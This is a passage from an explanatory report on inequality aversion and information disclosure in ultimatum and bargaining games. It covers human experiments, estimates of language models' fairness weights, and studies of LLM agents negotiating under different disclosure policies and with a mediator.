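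Some people seem to value fair chances for their own sake. Saito cites an experiment by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni that let 60 people take one euro, donate it to the Red Cross, or leave the choice to a fair random draw. A quarter chose the draw. Someone who cared only about outcomes would have no reason to prefer the draw to both certain options. Saito calculates that a person with α = 1 and β = 0.6, values that Fehr and Schmidt assign to 30% of the population, would share the chance of a prize equally only if δ were at least 0.875.

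But people may not apply the same standard before and after the uncertainty is resolved. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) found that participants most commonly chose the ex ante fair option beforehand and then switched to the ex post fair one. This would be a problem for a mediator whose deals depend on concealment. In the example, a responder that cares about outcomes and accepts 4.35 after hearing "large" has a utility of −4.95 if the sum turns out to be 18, so it would rather have refused. This happens in 30% of all cases, whereas with full disclosure the responder never regrets a deal. The mediator's policy therefore works only if the responder can't withdraw once it learns the sum.

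### What people do when they can't see the sum

The example predicts that a responder gets more money when neither side can see the sum. In experiments with people, responders have generally received less when the sum was hidden from them. But unlike in the example, the proposers in these experiments usually knew something that the responders didn't.

Croson (1996), in *Information in Ultimatum Games*, had Harvard students divide $10 in a single round. When responders knew the sum, proposers offered them $4.50 on average, and responders refused 7% of the offers. When only the proposers knew it, the average offer was $3.57 and the refusal rate was 4%. Excluding one responder who guessed $50, the uninformed responders thought the sum was about $7.50 on average, so a low offer seemed fairer to them than it was.

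Croson also had some proposers offer percentages instead of dollars. For these offers, hiding the sum lowered the average only from $4.20 to $3.92, a difference that could easily be chance with fewer than 30 offers in each group. This fits the prediction that concealment matters less when the parties bargain over shares. But responders who knew the sum refused 21% of the percentage offers, three times the rate for dollar offers, even though both kinds of offer gave them the same information. Croson suggests that percentages made people think more about fairness. The Fehr–Schmidt formula doesn't allow for this, since it depends only on the payoffs.

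An experiment by Rapoport, Sundali and Potter, which Croson describes, is harder to reconcile with the 6-or-18 example. Proposers knew the sum, while responders knew only the range of possible sums. When the experimenters widened this range without changing the average, proposers offered less and responders accepted these smaller offers more often. A Fehr–Schmidt responder that learned nothing from the offer would never become easier to satisfy as the range widened, and above the kink it would demand more. But real responders could take a low offer as a sign that the sum was small, which is easier to believe when the range is wider.

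Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996), in *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, gave pairs 100 chips to divide. Each chip was worth three times as much to one player as to the other, so the players could disagree about whether a fair split meant equal chips or equal money. When the chips were worth more to the proposer, an equal split of chips gave the proposer three times as much money, and an equal split of money required an offer of 75 chips. In different versions of the game, both players, only the proposer, or only the responder knew what a chip was worth to the other side. Proposers generally favoured whichever definition of fairness suited them. Responders were significantly more likely to refuse an unequal split of the money if the proposer had intended it than if the proposer clearly hadn't.

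Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, separated the effects of informing each side. They had 374 people at Wharton and Stanford play 30 rounds as buyers or sellers, with new partners drawn at random. An item was worth 70 or 90 to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30, with each value equally likely. The buyer, as proposer, named a price, and the seller accepted or refused. Everyone knew their own value or cost. The experiment had four versions, which varied whether the buyer also knew the seller's cost and whether the seller also knew the buyer's value. The table shows the results for the last ten rounds, when the players had experience. Inequality is how much more the buyer earned than the seller, as a percentage of the available surplus. It is counted as zero when the seller earned at least as much as the buyer or refused.

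| Who knew the size of the surplus | Inequality | Buyer's share | Seller's share | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.2% | 49.2% | 39.0% | 11.8% |
| Only the seller | 20.1% | 53.8% | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| Only the buyer | 20.6% | 54.9% | 34.5% | 10.6% |
| Neither | 25.0% | 54.2% | 31.9% | 13.9% |

Inequality was twice as high when one side lacked information, and higher still when both did. Most of the change in offers came from buyers who valued the item at 90. When sellers couldn't see the buyer's value, these buyers offered about as little as buyers with a value of 70 and expected sellers to accept. Among buyers who knew the seller's cost, those with a value of 90 offered 6.8 units less when the seller was uninformed.

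Sellers made this easier by overestimating how likely many low offers were to have come from low-value buyers, even though Huang and colleagues paid them for accurate estimates. Sellers were also more forgiving of buyers who couldn't know that an offer was unfair. Among sellers who didn't know the buyer's value, those with a cost of 30 were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer if the buyer also didn't know the seller's cost.

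Huang and colleagues worked out what selfish players and Fehr–Schmidt players would do in each version, but neither model predicted the observed changes well. For example, a seller with a cost of 10 and α = 1 would accept no less than a third of the surplus. The surplus is either 60 or 80, so an informed seller's minimum would be 20 or 26.7. If both kinds of buyer make the same offer and the seller understands this, the minimum would be a third of the average surplus, or 23.3. This equals the average of 20 and 26.7, so hiding the buyer's value shouldn't lower the seller's average earnings, but in the experiment it did. A seller who wrongly believed that the buyer's value was always 70 would accept 20.

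Other theories explain some of the results. Bolton and Ockenfels's model, in which the dislike of inequality need not be linear, could explain why sellers are more willing to accept an offer that might be fair. If sellers try to infer the surplus from the offer, that would explain why high-value buyers imitate low-value ones, but not why sellers overestimate the number of low-value buyers or accept more readily when buyers are uninformed. Huang and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future work, that sellers want to believe they are being treated fairly because this makes it easier to accept the money.

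Despite these results, the Fehr–Schmidt formula can still be useful. In Schwaninger's (2021) *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, two people bargained freely over payoffs for themselves and a passive third person, and the formula explained their agreements better than two other models of inequality aversion. But Cooper and Kagel conclude from their survey that no single model explains all the experiments. The prediction from the 6-or-18 example also remains untested here, because even in the version where neither side knew the surplus, buyers knew their own values and could use that knowledge against sellers.

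Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment by Blount in which responders demanded about as much from a disinterested third party as from a proposer who would keep the rest, though they would accept lower offers when a computer generated them at random. This gives little support to the idea that people would resent unequal terms less if they came from a mediator with no stake in them.

### Whether concealment is fair to the responder

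If the proposer already knows the sum, a mediator that hides it from the responder is probably exploiting the responder's sense of fairness. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, sellers always earned more when they were informed. Refusal rates hardly differed between the four versions, so concealment did not save deals that would otherwise have failed. A mediator could defend its policy by arguing that messages can't, on average, mislead a responder that knows the policy and reasons correctly. That defence fails if responders give proposers too much benefit of the doubt.

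The mediator may also want to hide facts about the responder from the proposer. Buyers in that experiment earned the least when both sides were informed, so when the seller knew their value, they did better not knowing the seller's cost. But sellers earned more when buyers knew their costs. A mediator that wanted the most equal outcomes would have informed both sides, but buyers would have had reason to prefer one that withheld some information.

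Concealment is less clearly exploitative when neither party knows the sum. In the 6-or-18 example, it moves money from the proposer to the responder, but the responder is no better or worse off by its own standards. If the responder is a software agent, an owner who cares only about money gains up to 0.45, while an owner who shares the agent's dislike of inequality gains nothing.

The conflict is sharper if the proposer can't adjust its offer. Suppose a contract fixes the offer at 3.48, whatever the mediator discloses. The responder always accepts if it doesn't learn the sum, but if it does, it accepts when the sum is 6 and refuses when the sum is 18.

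| Offer fixed at 3.48 | Responder's average money | Proposer's average money | Responder's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 2.44 | 1.76 | 2.27 |
| No disclosure | 3.48 | 6.12 | 0 |

Both sides earn more money when the mediator conceals the sum, but the responder is worse off by its own standards because it can no longer refuse the deals it finds most unequal. Whether this wrongs the responder depends on whether its dislike of inequality is a considered value. If so, the mediator has bypassed that value to produce more trade. But concealment may help the responder if the dislike is a reaction it would rather not have, such as a flash of envy that loses it money.

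The mediator could ask the responder which policy it prefers before anyone knows the sum. With the offer fixed at 3.48, the responder in the example would choose full disclosure, even though it would earn 1.04 less. When the proposer can adjust the offer, the responder is indifferent between the policies, so the mediator itself would have to decide whether the responder's money or the final gap matters more.

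## Whether language models dislike inequality

The mediator in the 6-or-18 example knew that the responder had α = 1 and β = 0.25. A mediator working with AI agents would have to estimate these weights. For language models, the estimates depend heavily on the method, the model and its instructions.

### Estimating the two weights

Researchers usually infer α from the lowest offer a responder accepts. The responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting that offer, so if it is a share s of the sum, the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives α = s/(1 − 2s). The estimate becomes very sensitive to s near an equal split, rising from 2 at 40% to 4.5 at 45%.

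β is harder to estimate. The obvious test is a dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other can't refuse. But under the formula, a dictator gives nothing if β is below 0.5 and half if β is above 0.5, a limitation that *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) points out. A single gift shows only which side of 0.5 the dictator is on. A series of choices reveals more. For example, a dictator that is indifferent between keeping all of $10 and having both players receive $7 has a β of 0.3.

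*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) estimated both weights from the ultimatum game. It took α from the point where a model accepted more than half of the offers, and β from the model's average offer as proposer. It left out models that couldn't work out how much each player would receive. The rest, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, generally had a higher β and a lower α than people.

This method can mislead because a proposer that cares only about money may still offer 40% if it expects the responder to refuse a lower offer. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models play both games. DeepSeek-R1 gave away almost nothing as a dictator but often offered more when the other player could refuse, and in its written reasoning it considered how little it could safely offer. Anyone relying on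 its ultimatum offers would mistake this caution for guilt. Five of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators than as proposers, which neither strategy nor a dislike of inequality can explain.

### A model that accepts almost any offer

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, used the same approach on Google's Gemma-7B. The model divided sums of 2 to 10 in whole units, making each decision 100 times. They estimate α at about 0.454 and β at about 0.542. The typical human ranges they cite are 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β, so α is usually larger than β in humans but smaller in the model.

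Corazzini and colleagues also report that Gemma-7B accepts any positive offer, which doesn't fit their estimate of α. A responder with an α of 0.454 should refuse anything below 23.8% of the sum, including 1 out of 5 and 2 out of 10. One that accepts 1 out of 10 has an α of at most 1/8. Averaging the highest α consistent with accepting every positive offer, for each sum from 3 to 10, gives only 0.34. They don't give the formula they used. When they told the model that the players were men or women, its acceptance threshold averaged about 1.5 units. That threshold would imply an α of 0.5 on a sum of 6, the middle of their range, so the model may have refused some of the smallest offers.

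If Gemma-7B really accepts every offer, its generosity may have little to do with inequality. An agent that values the other side's money as much as its own would accept 1 out of 10, because refusing would destroy all 10. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, this agent has β = 0.5 and α = −0.5. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out negative values of α, but a concern for the total payoff would look like a high β with a very low α.

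Other models seem much less tolerant of unequal splits. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 4,068 simulated agents and 1,159 people watched one player divide 30 points with another. Each observer had 10 points and could give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to wipe out the divider's earnings. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing took more points. The agents, which ran on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, punished far more often than people did. Their punishment rate jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14, and it stayed high for more unequal splits. The number of points required generally affected the agents less than it affected people, though the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people in this respect.

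The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts a more gradual response. For three people, it averages each person's gaps with the other two, so the observer's gain from punishing rises by α/2 for every point the divider takes, and the first point adds no more than any other. The agents behaved more as if they were following a rule to punish any unequal split. If they also followed this rule when acting as responders, they would refuse an offer of 14 points out of 30, which the formula predicts only when α is above 7.

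These results need not contradict the ones for Gemma-7B, but a mediator can't use one experiment to predict the results of the other. The models were different, and an observer has no share of the sum to lose. Liu and colleagues also asked their agents to report their emotions, and found that this request alone increased punishment.

### Measurements on newer models

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B on 15 sets of choices designed to reveal preferences and on three games about public goods and shared resources, played against scripted partners. They then estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs and an environmental outcome. The weight on the gap ranges from −1 for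 choices that favor inequality to 1 for choices based only on avoiding it.

When the models had no instructions about what to value, this weight was close to zero for all three models, in both the choice tests and the games. In the tests, they valued their partner's money about as much as their own, but in the games they valued almost only their own. Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, because it persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

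This is the best evidence here that current models have no strong dislike of inequality by default. But Abels and colleagues used the same weight for being ahead and being behind, so their estimates don't separate α from β. They also didn't include an ultimatum game, so we don't know which offers these models would refuse.

Models from different companies also bargain differently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the sum in ultimatum games, while OpenAI's newest models in the sample offered less. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, OpenAI's cooperation rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Cooperation isn't the same as inequality aversion, and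 Affonso found that it didn't predict how much a model demanded when bargaining. Still, changes this large suggest that a mediator should test each new version.

### What an instruction can change

Abels and colleagues also told the models what to value. The average estimated weight in the games was 0.98 when models were told to care only about reducing the gap and −0.99 when told to care only about increasing it. Moderate instructions worked less precisely, and a target of −0.5 produced an average of −0.27.

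Telling a model whom it is playing for can matter just as much. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to propose divisions of $10 to $10,000, either for themselves or as advice to a person. Llama 3.3 70B proposed offers about 72 percentage points lower when advising a person. When it played for itself against another AI, it gave away nearly everything. The wording of the two requests also differed, so whom the model was playing for may not explain the whole change.

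The opponent mattered too, but not in a consistent direction. A version of DeepSeek-R1 offered 27 points more to a human than to an AI, while Gemma 3 27B offered 24 points less. The share Llama 3.2 3B offered fell by about 13 points with each tenfold increase in the stakes. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, multiplying every payoff by ten shouldn't change the acceptable share. Polachek and colleagues found that most of their models also offered less if the prompt said they already had 493 rupees. Adding a sentence that asked for human-like decisions made most of the models more generous.

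Generous offers can have different causes. Araujo and Uhlig at first suggested that models offering more than half had learned excessive politeness from training on human feedback. In another version of the paper, they conclude that these offers reflect the risk of refusal. In that case the offers wouldn't be altruistic, though the calculation would be strange, since a model that offers 90% gives up most of the sum to avoid a refusal.

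Instructions don't always work, either. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) assigned greedy, fair or selfless beliefs to models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. Models assigned selfless beliefs should have kept at most 30% of the sum when proposing a split, but they didn't do so consistently.

A model may have a stable preference that instructions partly hide. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. It studied Llama-3.1-8B, which gave away 46% of its money in the dictator game by default, 49% when told to be generous and 22% when told to be selfish. The researchers compared the model's internal activity under the generous and selfish instructions and identified features that differed. Pushing these features in the generous direction, with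 no instruction to be generous, increased giving. It also raised both the offers the model made in the ultimatum game and the lowest offer it would accept, but hardly affected its answers to reasoning puzzles. If the model had only become more concerned for the other player, it would have accepted lower offers, so the features seem to represent something closer to fairness.

But these features also respond to instructions, since that is how Zhang and colleagues found them. A shared mechanism can produce consistent behaviour across games without fixing how fair-minded the model is. The evidence fits better with a learned response whose strength depends on the prompt than with a fixed preference. For a mediator, α and β describe a model together with its instructions, so an estimate made with a blank prompt may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves when working for someone.

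A mediator could do better by watching how the agent behaves in another game under the same instructions. Abels and colleagues fitted a model to an agent's behaviour in one game and used it to predict the agent's choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those made by assuming the agent followed its instructions perfectly. However, the agents knew in advance what rules their partners followed, so this may not carry over to bargaining with a stranger.

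### What people expect of an agent acting for them

Owners might want their agents to be fairer than they are themselves, or less fair. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,658 people in the UK and US rated decisions made by people and by language models acting for people. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so their ratings show what they thought most people would say, not their own opinions. They rated a division of money as less appropriate when a model had made it for someone, and refusing an offer as more appropriate when the offer came from a model. But they rated a refusal as no less appropriate when a model made it. People seem willing to let an agent enforce fairness for them, even if they are wary of letting it divide the money.

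Human responders also care who benefits from the agent's earnings. In a bargaining experiment in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), people offered less to a GPT-based agent than to another person, and they accepted the agent's unfair offers more readily when its earnings could go to another participant. A mediator may therefore change which offers a person accepts by telling them whom the agent represents.

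An owner also has a selfish reason to give an agent a strong dislike of inequality. If the proposer knows the responder's α, raising it from 0.454 to 1 increases the smallest acceptable offer from 23.8% to 33.3% of the sum. This works only if the proposer believes the agent will refuse anything smaller. Strict agents could also affect how other people bargain. In simulations from *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026), AI responders that always refused low offers spread fair behaviour among people more effectively than AI proposers that always offered half.

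### Choosing a policy without knowing α

Underestimating α loses a proposer much more than overestimating it. Two published values are 0.454, for Gemma-7B, and 1, the top of the human range that Corazzini and colleagues cite. When the sum is 100, the responder's minimum is 23.8 at the first value and 33.3 at the second. A proposer that offers 33.3 when 23.8 would have been enough loses 9.5. If it offers 23.8 when the minimum is 33.3, the responder rejects the offer and the proposer loses the 66.7 it could have kept. The lower offer has the higher expected payoff only if the proposer is at least 87.5% sure that α is 0.454.

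The mediator faces a similar problem when it chooses a signal policy. Suppose again that the sum is 18 with probability 0.3 and 6 otherwise, but a contract now fixes the offer at 3. The mediator wants as many deals as possible. If the sum is 6, the split is equal and the responder's utility is 3. If it is 18, the proposer keeps 15 and the responder's utility is 3 − 12α. The responder accepts if it believes the chance of the larger sum is at most 1/(4α). That limit is 55% when α is 0.454 and 25% when α is 1. β doesn't matter, because the responder never gets more than the proposer.

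If α is 0.454, the responder always accepts, even if the mediator says nothing. If α is 1, the responder rejects when the mediator says nothing, because a 30% chance that the sum is 18 is too high. The mediator should then recommend accepting whenever the sum is 6, and with probability 7/9 when it is 18. Given this recommendation, the chance that the sum is 18 falls to 25%, which is just low enough for the responder to accept. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that a tenth of people have an α of 4. To persuade a responder with that α, the mediator can recommend accepting with probability at most 7/45 when the sum is 18. The table shows the chance of a deal under each policy for different true values of α.

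| Signal policy | α = 0.125 | α = 0.454 | α = 1 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Designed for α = 1 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| Designed for α = 4 | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Disclose the sum | 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A recommendation to accept that persuades a responder with a high α will also persuade any responder with a lower α. A mediator that knows only a range for α can therefore design its recommendations for the highest value in that range. If α is between 0.454 and 1, designing for 1 guarantees a deal at least 93% of the time. Full disclosure requires no estimate of α, but allows fewer deals.

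A mediator can sometimes get more deals by not designing for the most inequality-averse agent. Fehr and Schmidt's rough distribution for people gives 30% an α of 0, 30% an α of 0.5, 30% an α of 1 and 10% an α of 4. With a responder drawn from this population, a deal happens 60% of the time if the mediator stays silent, 86% under the policy for α = 1, which gives up on persuading the strictest 10%, and 82% under the policy for α = 4. The concave envelope of the share of responders who would accept at each belief confirms that 86% is the maximum.

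For AI agents, the mediator would need a distribution measured on the models and instructions its users choose. The mediator should also leave some slack, because language models don't always choose the option their estimated preferences favour. Recommending acceptance 70% of the time when the sum is 18, rather than 7/9 of the time, lowers the chance of a deal from 93% to 91% and makes accepting strictly better for a responder with an α of 1.

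## Ten language models bargaining under three disclosure policies

A mediator could try different disclosure policies and see which works best, instead of estimating α and β. Erdogan and colleagues did this with ten models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash from Google, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Grok 4.3 and 4.7 from xAI. Each model bargained with copies of itself, under instructions to maximise its own gain. The agents always knew their own values or costs, and the policies differed only in what they revealed about the other agents.

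| Setting | Least | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents swap goods (90 markets) | Nothing about the other side | Which good the other side prefers | The other side's exact values |
| One seller, one buyer, one item (15 markets, each played with either side starting) | Only the range of possible values | That a mutually profitable price exists | The exact cost and value |
| Three buyers and three sellers in an auction (30 markets) | Nothing about the others | The ranking of buyers' values and of sellers' costs | All exact values and costs |

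Erdogan and colleagues scored both the final outcome and the best feasible proposal either agent made while bargaining. The difference shows how much the agents lost by not settling on the best deal they had found. For the auction, the researchers scored the pairs of buyers and sellers that the submitted prices would have matched.

### Agreement and balance in a single sale

In the sale of one item, the two sides alternated messages, up to a limit of two, four or six. The last message had to be an acceptance or a rejection. Because every deal in a given market creates the same surplus, the score measures how evenly the two sides divide it. If the seller's share is x, the score is 4x(1 − x). An equal split scores 1, a 70/30 split scores 0.84, a 94/6 split scores about 0.23, and no agreement scores 0.

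Full disclosure sometimes produced more deals, but the deals were much less equal. The overall score in the table is the agreement rate multiplied by the average balance among agreements.

| | Agreement | Balance among agreements | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages, coarse | 70% | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.1, four messages, full | 93.3% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages, coarse | 80% | 0.89 | 0.71 |
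| Grok 4.7, six messages, full | 100% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Each row covers 30 negotiations, so GPT-5.1 went from 21 deals to 28. With full information, Grok 4.7 closed every deal and so captured all the available surplus, even though its overall score fell sharply. For Grok 4.7, full disclosure is therefore the better policy for maximizing the number of deals, while coarse disclosure is better for producing even splits. The agents in its negotiations did make fair proposals, and the best of these scored 0.97 on average under full disclosure, compared with 0.79 under coarse disclosure, but the agents rarely settled on them.

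Most models did better with full information when they had time to talk. At six messages, full information raised the overall score of seven models and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, for example, while GPT-5.1's fell from 0.77 to 0.57.

The effect of full disclosure also depended on the size of the surplus. Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with each other. When the surplus was at most 15, full disclosure helped all six pairings by 8 to 78 points out of 100, presumably because exact numbers help agents find the narrow range of prices that works for both. When the surplus was above 35, it hurt the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points. This suggests revealing exact numbers only when the surplus is small. But agents that knew this policy would infer from the mediator's silence that the surplus was large,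 and the experiment doesn't show how they would respond.

### The advantage of starting

With two messages, the agent that starts makes the only offer, as in the ultimatum game. With coarse information, GPT-5.1's sellers got 68.8% of the surplus on average when they started and 27.4% when the buyer started. With full information, they got 97.3% and 0.4%.

This is close to how selfish agents play in theory. Suppose a seller has a cost of 40 and knows only that the buyer's value is higher, with every value from 40 to 100 equally likely. The seller's best price is 70, which half of the possible buyers refuse. Among those that accept, the seller's share of the surplus averages ln 2, or 69%. By the same reasoning, the seller averages 31% when the buyer starts. With full information, the starting agent asks for nearly everything and always gets a deal, so theory predicts more deals but less equal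 splits. The close match under coarse disclosure may be partly luck, because Erdogan and colleagues chose equal numbers of small, medium and large surpluses instead of drawing markets at random.

The coarse message is useless to the seller in this calculation. Buyers with values below 40 would never pay 70, so the seller would ask for 70 even if it didn't know that a deal was possible.

Averaged over both starting roles, GPT-5.1's sellers got 48% of the surplus under coarse disclosure and 49% under full disclosure. If a coin toss decided who started, the two policies would be about equally fair ex ante, but full disclosure would be far less fair ex post.

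The two-message games also give some evidence on which offers newer models refuse. Under full disclosure, balance among agreements was 0.02 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.06 for GPT-6 Sol, which corresponds to a responder accepting about 1% of the surplus and so having an α of at most about 0.01. But the agents were told that equality and fairness earned no reward, so this describes the models under those instructions.

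In theory, longer conversations shouldn't help the responder when both sides are fully informed. The agent that starts always makes the last possible offer, and since waiting carries no penalty, it can hold out until then and demand everything. Most models didn't behave this way. With six messages, balance reached 0.83 for both GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5, up from 0.24 with two messages. The models may have failed to plan for the last offer. A dislike of inequality is unlikely to be the main reason, since the same models accepted very little in the two-message game. Erdogan and colleagues ran every model at a low reasoning setting, so agents that reason more might reach less balanced deals.

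Grok 4.7 kept most of the advantage at six messages. Its sellers got 98.7% when they started and 17.4% when they didn't. GPT-5.1 also seems to have used the deadline. With full information, it made the last possible offer in 17 of 30 negotiations, and in 13 of those it asked for more than it had before. With coarse information, it made the last offer in 5 negotiations and raised its demand in 2 of them.

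Information helps an agent little if it can't make an offer. Compared with coarse disclosure, revealing both numbers to the seller alone raised the seller's gain for all ten models when the seller started the two-message game. When the buyer started, the seller gained nothing or did worse with nine of the ten.

### Swaps and auctions

When two agents swap goods, the terms affect both the total gain and how it is divided. In one of the 90 markets, A has three units of one good and one of another, which we can call apples and pears. B has one apple and three pears. A values an apple at 5 and a pear at 95, and B values an apple at 55 and a pear at 45. If they swap three apples for three pears, A gains 270 and B gains 30. But B could ask for three apples in return for one pear. B would then gain 120 and A 80, so the total would fall from 300 to 200.

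With coarse information, B knows only that A prefers pears. A might value an apple at 45 and a pear at 55, and would then refuse to give three apples for one pear. With full information, B can see that A would gain from this trade. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers the other side's gain and the total gain. In markets like this one, where B has more opportunity to make such counteroffers, full disclosure raised GPT-6 Sol's average number of extractive counteroffers from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total gain, and A's fell by 22.5%.

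The table shows how much of the maximum total gain some of the models achieved.

| Setting | Model | Coarse | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swap | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Swap | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Swap | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
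| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the swaps, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 found nearly all the gains once they knew which good the other side preferred, so exact values could do little except help them demand more. Exact values could help Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna more. They also help more when the problem is harder. With ten goods instead of two, full disclosure beat coarse disclosure for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8% under coarse disclosure to 80.4% under full disclosure.

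In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents the other side's preferences in negotiations over several issues. The agents understood these preferences early on but didn't reliably get better results for themselves. Opening offers influenced the final agreements more than the agents' priorities did.

In the auction, everyone names a price at the same time. The rules match the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Full disclosure lowered total gains for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The submitted prices still matched buyers and sellers so well that over 99% of the possible gains would have been realised if every profitable pair had traded. But sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less,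 so many of these pairs did not trade. The losses were largest where even the least profitable trade had a lot of surplus to divide.

A mediator might help here without revealing any values. If one buyer and one seller each have to name a price, they can trade at any price between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, as long as both name it. A mediator that knew both numbers could recommend the midpoint to both sides. Neither would gain by naming a different price, since trying for a better one would lose the deal. Erdogan and colleagues didn't try such recommendations.

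Telling agents more about each other can also do harm outside bargaining. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) let groups of ten agents see varying amounts of each other's past behaviour. More information generally helped, or made no difference, in games where the agents' interests were mostly aligned. In a game where each agent could benefit from a common fund without contributing, the group did best when agents couldn't see each other's choices. All the agents ran on one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and tended to copy what they saw. The auction agents couldn't see each other's bids, so their losses have a different cause.

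### A mediator that proposes trades

Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator, using four models and 30 markets in which B has more opportunity to extract. They instructed a third copy of the same model to maximise the total gain, and it proposed one trade. Each side privately accepted or refused it, and the trade went ahead only if both accepted. The disclosure condition determined what information the mediator had.

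With full information, the mediated trades came close to the maximum total gain. In direct negotiation on the same markets, all four models did better with coarse information than with full information. Direct negotiation also beat mediation with the least information and with coarse information, because agents could learn from talking to each other while the mediator had only one guess. So exact values seem more useful to a mediator than to the parties.

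But the experiment can't show that the difference comes from who holds the information. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that the decision-maker's objective, its prompt and the communication protocol all changed along with the recipient. The change in protocol could explain much of the result. In the example with apples and pears, the mediator would propose swapping three apples for three pears, giving B a gain of 30. B should accept because it would otherwise gain nothing. In direct negotiation, B could counter by asking for three apples for one pear. A fairer comparison would let the agents make counteroffers to the mediator, or let one self-interested agent make a single final offer.

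This mediator doesn't use a signal policy either. It doesn't commit in advance to how its proposals will depend on the values, and the agents already know what each trade is worth to them, so it has little to persuade them of. It also gets the values directly instead of asking the agents, so they can't lie about them.

Maximising the total gain can also produce lopsided deals. In the example, B would get 10% of the gains. If B could see how much A gained, it would accept only if its α was at most 1/8. The mediator could propose three apples for two pears instead, which would give A 175 and B 75, but the total would fall from 300 to 250. Or the mediator could keep A's values secret so B couldn't tell how unequal the deal was, which raises the same ethical questions as hiding the size of the sum in the 6-or-18 example.

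### Slow deals, bad deals and broken deals

Agents with more time almost always reach a deal, but they can take longer than they need to. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The agents could make offers for up to ten rounds.

| | Language models | Theoretical benchmark |
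|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible surplus | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share after discounting for delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

Discounting explains the large gap in the last row. The agents' instructions gave each side a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9 per round. A payoff in the third round counts for 81% of its original value at 0.9, but only 16% at 0.4. A round between two programs takes seconds, so real firms wouldn't necessarily lose a third of the surplus. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figure as a stress test.

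The study suggests that a mediator could help mainly by saving time, since almost every negotiation ended in a deal, though it included no mediator and didn't vary disclosure. A mediator that learned the buyer's demand could propose the right contract immediately. Honest reports might be easier to get than theory assumes, since buyers that made the first offer mostly revealed their type, asking for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. They might be less honest with a mediator if lying were more profitable.

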